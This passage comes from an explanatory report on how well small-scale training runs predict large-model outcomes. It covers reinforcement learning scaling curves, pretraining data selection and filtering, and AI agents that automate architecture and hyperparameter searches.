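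The Qwen team also dropped the mixing matrix after finding that it added little once the model could read the streams more flexibly. Liu and colleagues noticed that the matrices mHC learns are close to the identity anyway. They think mixing is still worthwhile under a looser constraint, and their version scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher on average than the best doubly stochastic design in each of three small models. That advantage is modest, and they have not tested their version in models above 1.5 billion parameters.

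## Reinforcement learning recipes and early leaders that are overtaken

Developers usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and learns from its own attempts. Short tests are risky here because the model's score rises and then levels off, and the recipe whose score rises fastest may level off lowest. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) proposes fitting a curve to the early part of each run and choosing the recipe whose curve levels off highest. Its experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour).

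### Learning from answers that a program can check

This kind of training needs problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, usually reasoning at length before it answers, and a program gives each solution a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. In GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, the size of the push for solution $i$ is

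$$a_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all solutions to the same problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25, so the numerator is 0.75 for a right solution and −0.25 for a wrong one. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model therefore has to solve some of its problems before training can start to help.

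### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000 of them for validation. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each held-back problem 16 times. The team then fitted a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the pass rate $R$ as a function of compute $C$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

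Here $R_0$ is the pass rate before training and $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The power laws used for pretraining worked badly for reinforcement learning. A power law fitted to one long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours, the predicted ceiling fell to 0.74, whereas the sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases.

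Two of the team's fitted curves show how an early leader can lose. They come from the same recipe with different batch sizes, 768 and 2,048 solutions per update. The smaller batch has $A=0.610$, $B=1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}542$ GPU-hours, while the larger has $A=0.645$, $B=1.70$ and $C_{\text{mid}}=10{,}909$. If both start from a pass rate of 0.30 (an assumed value), the formula gives:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, smaller batch | Pass rate, larger batch |
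|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 8,000 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 38,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Starting rates between 0.20 and 0.40 would put the crossing between 30,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. Longer reasoning has a similar effect. When the team raised the limit on solution length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first, but the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645.

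Fitting a curve doesn't fully solve the problem, because very early results contain little information about the ceiling. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula is approximately

$$R(C)\approx R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}\,C^{B}.$$

The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only in one combined factor, so a high ceiling reached late looks the same as a low ceiling reached early. Suppose the larger batch had a ceiling of 0.50 and a midpoint of 7,900 GPU-hours. Its pass rate at 4,000 GPU-hours would be 0.348 instead of 0.353, a difference that noise could easily hide. A short test is therefore least reliable for recipes that start slowly, where a forecast would be most useful. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with models trained on chess puzzles in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Most of their runs ended before the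 curve leveled off, so they fitted straight lines against the logarithm of compute and did not estimate the ceiling for those runs.

### Which choices moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues began with a recipe similar to GRPO and changed one part at a time, mostly in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Two of the most important changes concerned how the algorithm uses solutions generated by a slightly older version of the model. This delay arises because some chips generate solutions while others update the model. To correct for it, the algorithm weights each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it.

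Some chips generate text and others train the model, and their software computes slightly different probabilities even when the models are identical. These differences distort the ratio between the two probabilities, which is used in training. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduces the differences, and this change raised the fitted performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. MiniMax had already found the problem while training M1.

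The other important change was the loss, the formula that turns rewards and ratios into an update. The starting recipe used DAPO, which drops a token from the update once its ratio has moved too far. CISPO, MiniMax's alternative, limits the ratio but keeps the token in the update. GSPO uses one ratio for a whole solution. CISPO and GSPO both had a much higher ceiling than DAPO. DAPO's ceiling was also sensitive to the ratio cutoff, while CISPO gave nearly the same results over a wide range of limits.

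Other changes, such as to how the algorithm averages the loss over tokens and how it rescales rewards, mainly affected speed. Sending each new version of the model straight to the chips that generate solutions also made training faster, because those chips were idle less often. That gain depends partly on the computer system, since the study measures compute in GPU-hours, which include idle time.

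The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version had about the same ceiling, within the 0.02 error margin that the team had estimated from three repeated runs. The 32-bit last layer had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the original recipe, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in ScaleRL. As with the transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the value of a change depended on the rest of the design. A developer who tested each idea by adding it to an old recipe would have overestimated how much some of them could improve a good one.

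ScaleRL also had a higher fitted ceiling than four published recipes, including DeepSeek's GRPO and the one MiniMax used for M1. Some recipes that looked better at small budgets fell behind at larger ones. The comparison probably favors ScaleRL somewhat, because the team developed it on this model and these problems, while the other recipes were developed elsewhere.

### How hard the forecasts were

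In the longest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run and predicted the next 50,000. The measured pass rates followed the prediction closely. This is good evidence that the recipe stays stable, but the forecast was easier than it sounds. According to the fitted curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. Unless the starting pass rate was very low, the pass rate had only one or two percentage points left to rise in the predicted half, about the same as the error margin on the ceiling.

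The other main forecasts also started after most of the gain had been made. Forecasts for the 16,000-hour runs used fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours, by which point standard ScaleRL had made about 90% of its gain. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, the team extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, again starting at about 90%. Choosing a recipe for a 100,000-hour run after a 4,000-hour test would mean extrapolating 25-fold, often from a point where much less of the gain had been made.

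The shortest runs also provided few data points. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't yet follow the sigmoid. At one measurement per 100 steps, a run of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours leaves about 13 to 17 points to estimate three constants. In the longest run, the estimated ceiling was 0.645 with or without the early data. But less stable recipes often leveled off or diverged in that early stretch, and a developer testing a new recipe doesn't yet know whether it is stable.

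Some recipes broke down after the early, low-compute stage. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and GRPO after about 6,000. No sigmoid fit could have predicted this, because a sigmoid can only rise. The share of solutions cut off by the length limit did give some warning. At a batch size of 768, training usually broke down once that share reached 10 to 15%. With ScaleRL, it stayed below 5% for most of the run. Developers can track this share in a short test, much as they can track the size of attention scores in pretraining.

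The sigmoid also may not always be the right curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two separate runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted each run's first 200 steps with a sigmoid and with a straight line that rises without a ceiling as the logarithm of compute increases. Both fitted almost equally well. When the team continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run leveled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

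A forecast can also be wrong about the model's wider usefulness even when it is right about the validation problems. Khatri and colleagues found that, with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation pass rate was still rising.

### Whether results carry over from smaller models

All of these forecasts used the early part of a run to predict the rest of the same run. Testing recipes on a smaller model would save more compute, but it requires extrapolating from one model size to another.

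For a single recipe, it can work. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. They fitted the failure rate $L$ (the share of answers that are wrong) for a model with $N$ parameters as

$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N},$$

so larger models learn faster, but with diminishing returns. Constants fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Like OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, though, this extrapolates one recipe and can't show whether another would have been better.

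Google DeepMind had similar success outside language models. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used small runs in two video games to choose the batch size and learning rate for runs with ten times the compute. In one game, the predicted settings scored 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best settings they tried. In the other, the scores were 63.5 and 64.8. But Zheng and colleagues doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment, because in one game the best model size did not always grow with compute.

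There is less evidence on whether rankings of recipes carry over. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of solutions per problem. Small numbers gave faster early progress, but larger ones overtook them as compute grew. This pattern held in three models from two families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but the best number depended on the model and the problems. We can't infer much about frontier models from such a narrow range of sizes.

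Khatri and colleagues found that a 32-bit last layer clearly helped the larger Scout model, although it hardly mattered in their 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place. They also found that GSPO sometimes failed partway through training. In the smaller model, they could recover by restarting from an earlier saved version, but in Scout the failures kept returning. A developer who had tested only the smaller model might have considered GSPO safe.

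*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a more dramatic reversal in a comparison of training methods on school mathematics problems. The three methods below learn from a fixed set of answers, so they are only related to the reinforcement learning described above. Supervised fine-tuning imitates correct solutions, while DPO and SimPO learn from pairs of better and worse ones. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

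| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO goes from last to first, but much of this has to do with how the models format their answers. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scores 62.9 instead of 10.7 if the grader accepts answers in any format. At 7 billion parameters, lenient grading raises supervised fine-tuning's score by 3.9 points and lowers SimPO's by 4.9, leaving them almost level at 80.3 and 80.9. Li also used the same learning rate for every method and size, and didn't run GRPO-style training above 1.5 billion parameters. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning recipes change rank as models grow.

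### Models that are too weak to learn

Small models may also be too weak for useful tests. Forethought argues that reinforcement learning on checkable problems works extremely poorly or not at all below a certain scale, because a model needs some successes to learn from, though it calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model produced the desired behavior 3.5% of the time before training and learned it almost perfectly. The 1.5-billion-parameter version started at 0.3%. If attempts succeed independently at those rates, a group of 16 has a 43% chance of containing at least one success for the larger model and a 5% chance for the smaller one.

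DeepSeek's results also suggest that model size matters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists scores on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics exam. With reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model reached 71.0 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0. The same Qwen model scored 72.6 after learning from solutions written by the larger model. But Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter MiMo reached 56.4 through reinforcement learning starting from Xiaomi's own pretrained model, so the Qwen model's size did not limit it to 47.0. *JustRL* (2025) reports that a simple recipe produced steady improvement over thousands of steps at 1.5 billion parameters.

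The amount of pretraining may matter more than model size. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss after pretraining closely predicted performance after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster, while size had a weaker effect. A small model with plenty of pretraining could therefore be a better stand-in for a frontier model than a larger one with little pretraining.

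Even when small models do learn, the gains can be hard to measure. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several published versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and was then trained further with reinforcement learning. Most showed no significant gain from the reinforcement learning, and only one improved robustly across benchmarks. A lab that ranked recipes by the originally reported scores would have been relying partly on noise.

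DeepSeek first experimented with a 30-billion-parameter model, and the promising results gave it the confidence to train one with 660 billion, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This shows that a trial on a model about one-twentieth the size can be useful, although the paper doesn't compare rival recipes at both sizes. The smaller model was still large, and the full run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, took only 101,000 GPU-hours.

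Developers can give a small model easier problems so that it succeeds often enough to learn, but the difficulty can change which recipe works best. The *IsoCompute Playbook* tested adding two terms to the loss, one to keep the model's answers varied and one to keep the model close to its starting point. These terms helped on problems that the model already solved 30 to 60% of the time, but made training unstable on problems that it solved at most about 6% of the time. The same problems can be hard for a small model and easy for a large one, so testing both models on them could favor the wrong recipe. It may be better to give each model problems that it solves at the same rate, but none of these studies tested whether recipe rankings would then carry over from the small model to the large one.

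## Choosing training data with small models

In pretraining, developers often keep the training recipe fixed and compare datasets. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers have to decide which pages to discard, how strictly to remove near-duplicates, and how much code or scientific writing to mix in. They usually train a small model on each candidate dataset and keep the dataset that gives the best model. Data teams at frontier companies do this routinely and then recommend a dataset to the team that trains the full-sized model, according to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

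### Why loss can't settle the choice

Researchers can compare architectures by loss because models with equal loss usually have equal ability, but Lourie and colleagues warn that this holds only when the training data stays the same. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, points out that easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. A model trained on near-identical product listings could predict more listings almost perfectly but be useless for anything else. Testing every model on the same held-out text avoids this problem but favors whichever dataset most resembles that text.

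Developers therefore also compare benchmark scores, but which dataset scores higher can depend on the benchmarks chosen. The Apple researchers selected web pages that resembled questions from ten standard benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on those pages averaged 66.5 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 64.8 for one trained on DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filtered dataset. On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained on the selected pages averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for the DCLM-Baseline model.

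Small models also answer many benchmark questions no better than chance. In the Apple experiments, the smallest setting at which models trained on most of the datasets beat random guessing on MMLU was 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, or about $6\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. If two smaller models both score 25% on four-option questions, researchers can't tell from those scores which dataset is better.

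### How often small models pick the better dataset

*DataDecide*, from the Allen Institute for AI, measures how well the usual method works. The researchers trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. They scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then checked whether the better dataset in each of the 300 pairs was the same for small models as for models with 1 billion parameters. The share of pairs where it was the same is the pairwise decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. Models with 150 million parameters gave an accuracy of about 80%, with roughly 2% of the compute of the largest models.

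Some benchmarks were much more useful than others. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, gave consistent rankings with about a hundred-thousandth of the full compute. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was hardly better than guessing until the models were nearly as well trained as the final ones.

Small models became more informative when the researchers recorded the probability the models assigned to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. On two programming benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. It didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks, and on several others it lost its advantage as the test models approached full size. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a similar limit in automated searches for the best mixture of data sources. Tiny models can guide these searches for simple general abilities but become inaccurate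 for mathematics and code because they have had too little training.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference between benchmarks. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over the last few saved versions of a run, with both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79, though neither quantity did so alone. A developer can raise the ratio without training larger models, for example by averaging scores over several saved versions or dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark.

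### What an accuracy of 80% means

A developer who chooses between two datasets with 80% accuracy picks the worse one a fifth of the time. Over ten independent choices, the developer gets eight right on average, but the chance of getting all ten right is only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

Picking the better option eight times out of ten is still useful. Suppose the better option in each choice makes training 10% more efficient than the worse one, and the gains multiply. Ten right choices would then make training $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as efficient as ten wrong ones. Eight right choices would make it 2.1 times as efficient, and the five expected from coin flips would make it 1.6 times as efficient.

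The average also doesn't show how much harder it is to rank datasets of similar quality. The table assumes that true quality and small-model scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.81, which gives an overall accuracy of 80%. The gap is measured in standard deviations of quality among the candidates.

| True gap between two datasets | Chance of picking the better one |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
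| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 97% |

Most mistakes therefore happen when comparing datasets of similar quality, where choosing the worse one does little damage. Under the same assumptions, a developer who picks the highest-scoring of 25 datasets gets on average 81% of the improvement that picking the best one would give. But a team that has already found the large improvements will mostly be comparing similar candidates. If it has a 60% chance of making each choice correctly, its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.6%.

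These calculations treat each mistake as independent. If one kind of data consistently looks better in small models than it does in large ones, a developer will keep making the same mistake, and repeating the test with new random seeds won't reveal it. The 80% figure also covers only about a fiftyfold increase in compute. A frontier run uses more than 100,000 times as much compute as the largest DataDecide models, and nobody can train 25 frontier models to measure the accuracy at that scale.

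### Training settings that reverse the ranking

Data teams usually train small models on every candidate dataset with the same settings. But the best settings depend on the data, and the team that trains the large model will tune them for the dataset it receives. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that data teams should use small tests to find the dataset that performs best with settings tuned for it.

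At one learning rate, a 125-million-parameter model trained on DCLM-Baseline had better loss and benchmark scores than the same model trained on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. The ranking reversed on both measures at a slightly higher learning rate, and both rates were ordinary choices.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. After one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on held-out text changes by approximately

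$$-\eta A+\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2B,$$

where $A$ measures how well the update from the training data agrees with the update that would most help on the held-out text, and $B$ measures the effect of curvature, which can make a large step overshoot. Suppose one dataset has $A=1.0$ and $B=8$, and another has $A=0.8$ and $B=4$. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first lowers the loss by 0.040 and the second by 0.035. At 0.15, the first lowers it by 0.060 and the second by 0.075.

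At a very low learning rate the curvature term hardly matters, so Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a tenth to a hundredth of the usual rate. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models' results was below 0.75. With very low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three families of small models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to ordering about 78% and 88% of dataset pairs correctly.

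That is a large improvement for a simple change, but the method has limits. A model trained at such a low learning rate learns little, and its ranking mainly reflects how closely each dataset resembles the held-out text, so the developer still has to choose that text well. The largest models tested had only 1 billion parameters. Every run used its data only once, so the experiments can't show what happens when a large run uses up a small dataset.

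### Filters that help at low compute and hurt at high compute

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied that situation in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* by shrinking the dataset instead of enlarging the run. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The last column gives the number of passes a run of 10 billion tokens would make over each dataset.

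| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| Pages with common English words | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| Pages without heavy repetition | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| Pages in English | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb (all three and others) | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline (also removes duplicates and low-scoring pages) | 2.1% | 14 million | 710 |

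Each model was scored by its average loss on three fixed collections of text. Unfiltered data went from the worst choice at low compute to the best at high compute, but it was best only when the model was large and the training run was long. With 330 million parameters or more, it eventually beat all five filters. With 15 million, it seemed unlikely ever to beat four of them, even in runs of 100 billion tokens.

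Repetition is one reason for the reversal. A strict filter leaves better pages but fewer of them, and a model learns less each time it rereads a page. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, start from a simple formula for this. If a text contains information $I$, a model that reads it $T$ times learns

$$I\,(1-e^{-\lambda T}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly it learns. Suppose a strict dataset contains one unit of information, and a loose one has five times as many pages but only two units, because most of the extra pages are poor. With $\lambda=0.5$, the formula gives:

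| Passes through the strict dataset | Passes through the loose dataset | Learned from strict | Learned from loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

Both models in each row are trained on the same amount of text. The strict dataset is twice as good in a short run, but by the tenth pass a model learns almost nothing more from it. These numbers are invented, but real datasets are small enough for repetition to matter. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so a training run as long as Kimi K2's, at 15.5 trillion tokens, would take about four passes through it. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which the returns from repetition diminish after about four passes.

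Model size also affects which data helps. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones can learn from it without losing much else. To test this, Mohri and colleagues added pages whose words they had shuffled. These pages made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with them than without. The exception was a mix with eight times as much shuffled text as original text, and even then the model was still improving when training stopped.

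An ordinary small test can't detect the effect of repetition. Training a 150-million-parameter model on 15 billion tokens would use only 0.4% of DCLM-Baseline, so no page would be repeated. To measure the effect, researchers have to shrink the dataset along with the model. Liu and colleagues did this in 27 runs with models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, varying how often the best pages were repeated. Standard scaling laws fitted to such runs overestimated how well larger models would perform. The researchers' own law, which accounts for quality and repetition, predicted results for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. As with the Chinchilla rule, better small experiments could apparently have predicted what ordinary ones missed.

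The compute at which the reversal would occur in a real training run is much less certain. Mohri and colleagues estimate that all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times their figure for current frontier pretraining. That forecast extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, and it leaves out synthetic data, which could supply more good text without repetition. For now, filtering clearly still helps. In the Apple experiments, which went up to about $10^{22}$ FLOPs, models trained on the best filtered data needed about a fifth of the compute to match those trained on lightly cleaned web text.

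Studies disagree on whether filters should loosen as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that the best filter kept the top 3% of text at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and the top 30% at $10^{23}$, even without repeated data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in similar experiments after allowing for noise, and suggests that the first paper's result depends on extrapolation. The case for loosening filters is therefore stronger when a run would otherwise have to repeat its data many times.

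### If most pretraining progress comes from data

These problems matter more if data has been the main source of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han argue that it was, at least from 2019 to 2025, because newer datasets produced a twelvefold gain in their experiment. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose filter uses a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Epoch AI also thinks better data explains much of recent progress, citing the billions of dollars companies spend on it and the growing use of synthetic text, but is not sure the figures support this explanation.

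The twelvefold gain is itself a small-scale result, and Patel and Han acknowledge that the gains from data might be smaller in large models, which can make better use of poor text. But their method could also understate the gains. At 20 tokens per parameter, their largest budget of $10^{19}$ FLOPs allows about 6 billion tokens, less than one pass through OpenWebText. A frontier run would have to repeat that dataset more than a thousand times, so the newer datasets' size would be a large advantage at that scale, which these tests barely measure. One of the datasets, the Pile, did much worse than OpenWebText in the experiments, but Patel and Han expect it to do better at larger scales because it is bigger.

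There is some evidence that data is the main source of progress, but it is harder to establish that small runs predict the effects of data choices less well than those of other choices. The studies of architectures and optimizers described earlier did not report how many pairwise choices their small runs got right, so their results can't be compared directly with DataDecide's 80%. If both claims are true, developers can't rely on small runs for some of their most valuable decisions. However, researchers developed DCLM-Baseline largely by ranking candidates at a single scale, so imperfect tests have evidently been good enough to produce large gains.

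Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. This seems plausible when datasets differ greatly in quality, because small models usually rank them correctly. It is less plausible for mathematics and code, where the smallest models give little signal, or for deciding how strictly to filter, where an automated search that never repeated its data would keep choosing filters too strict for the final run.

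## AI agents that screen ideas in small runs

Several groups have used AI agents for this kind of search. These agents are language models that can edit code and run programs without a person directing each step. An agent proposes a change to a training program, trains a small model for minutes or hours, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats the process. It can test hundreds of ideas in a few days. Researchers have tried some of the ideas that improved scores on larger models, with mixed results.

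### Karpathy's five-minute runs

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is the simplest system of this kind. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training procedure. Every run lasts exactly five minutes on one GPU, so the agent completes about 12 runs an hour, or about 100 overnight. The score is the loss per byte of held-out text, which doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

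Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, also let an agent work for two days on nanochat, a small project for training language models. Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 helpful changes, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that Karpathy had already tuned the project by hand, and that the agent ran its search on 12-layer models. The changes also helped at 24 layers, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

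The ideas did transfer, but only to a modestly larger scale. According to *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a 12-layer run takes about five minutes on a machine with eight H100 chips, so the two-hour run took only about 24 times as long on the same machine. The two-hour run uses about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, and a frontier run uses 2.5 million times as many.

The gain was also modest. Together, the 20 changes cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a 1.12x speedup, or an average of about 0.6% per change. Earlier that month, switching to a better dataset had cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.37x speedup.

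For a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a similar project that people had been speeding up, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. He wrote on Hacker News that some of the useful changes in that round were new pieces of architecture. Critics in the same discussion argued that most of the agent's earlier changes were ordinary tuning, which older automated methods could have done faster. That is plausible for batch sizes and learning rates, but the older methods need a person to list the possible changes in advance, while an agent can write new code.

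### ASI-Arch and its three stages

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search, this one for new forms of linear attention. The system, ASI-Arch, draws on notes from about 100 papers and on its own earlier results. It scores each design by giving equal weight to training loss, benchmark accuracy and a language model's assessment of the design. Designs that score well move on to larger tests. The compute figures below are based on six FLOPs per parameter per token.

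| Stage | Training tokens | Designs trained | FLOPs per run | FLOPs in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | 1 billion | 1,773 | $1.2\times10^{17}$ | $2.1\times10^{20}$ |
| 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | $2.0\times10^{18}$ | $3.1\times10^{20}$ |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | $1.2\times10^{20}$ | $5.9\times10^{20}$ |

In the first stage, 1,350 designs beat the baseline, an existing form of linear attention called DeltaNet. This stage rejected only a quarter of the designs, so most of the selection came later. At 1.3 billion parameters, all five finalists beat DeltaNet's average benchmark score, by 0.07 to 0.97 points. Four also beat Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers.

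The finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and by 0.29 on six new ones. The smaller gain on the new benchmarks looks like overfitting, but those benchmarks may just suit DeltaNet better. Mamba2, which this search played no part in choosing, beat DeltaNet by 0.71 points on the first set and trailed it by 0.13 on the second.

A bigger problem is that the finalists trained more slowly. They processed 18 to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48% more text in the same time. Xu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their comparison doesn't account for this difference. The system stopped a run for slowness only if it was more than twice as slow as the baseline, so the agents could sacrifice a lot of speed for accuracy.

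*ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to training data and training algorithms as well as architecture.

### A lead that mostly disappeared on one test

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) reports a search with far fewer trials and much longer runs. Sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with instructions based on a different scientific field, made 80 proposals and trained 63 models with about 150 million parameters. Two reviewing agents checked each proposal before training, and no design could take more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, GDN2. Every model got the same compute, so designs that needed more FLOPs per token were trained on less text.

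The winning design, CFDN, adds a second memory to GDN2 that gives every query the same background information, unlike the original memory, whose output depends on the query. The team then trained both designs at 1.3 billion parameters on about 87 billion tokens, using roughly 56 times the compute of the search runs.

| Test | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, quick test used in the search, 150 million parameters | 28.9 | 50.0 |
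| Retrieval, full test, 150 million | 25.8 | 29.8 |
| Retrieval, full test, 1.3 billion | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| Common sense, 150 million | 43.6 | 43.3 |
| Common sense, 1.3 billion | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Perplexity on WikiText, 150 million (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 |
| Perplexity on WikiText, 1.3 billion | 16.05 | 15.74 |

CFDN kept most of its advantage over GDN2 in predicting text as the models got larger. On WikiText, its loss was 0.9% lower than GDN2's in the small model and 0.7% lower in the large one. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, those differences are equivalent to about 20% and 15% of compute.

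The advantage in retrieval fell from 21 points on the quick test to 4 on the full test, with the model at the same size. The quick test had 768 questions, so chance in the choice of questions would typically move the difference by only two or three points. The drop more likely occurred because the two tests measure different things. The quick test gives the model the correct answer so far and checks whether it predicts the next token, while the full test makes the model write the whole answer. At 1.3 billion parameters, the advantage was only 0.4 points.

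Liu and colleagues also ran a search that rewarded only lower perplexity. Its winner had a much lower perplexity than CFDN on one of the two texts used for scoring (46.4 against 52.3), but did worse on the other text and on both common sense and retrieval. An agent given only the loss can therefore repeat MiniMax's mistake with hybrid attention many times.

### A method that did not help in production

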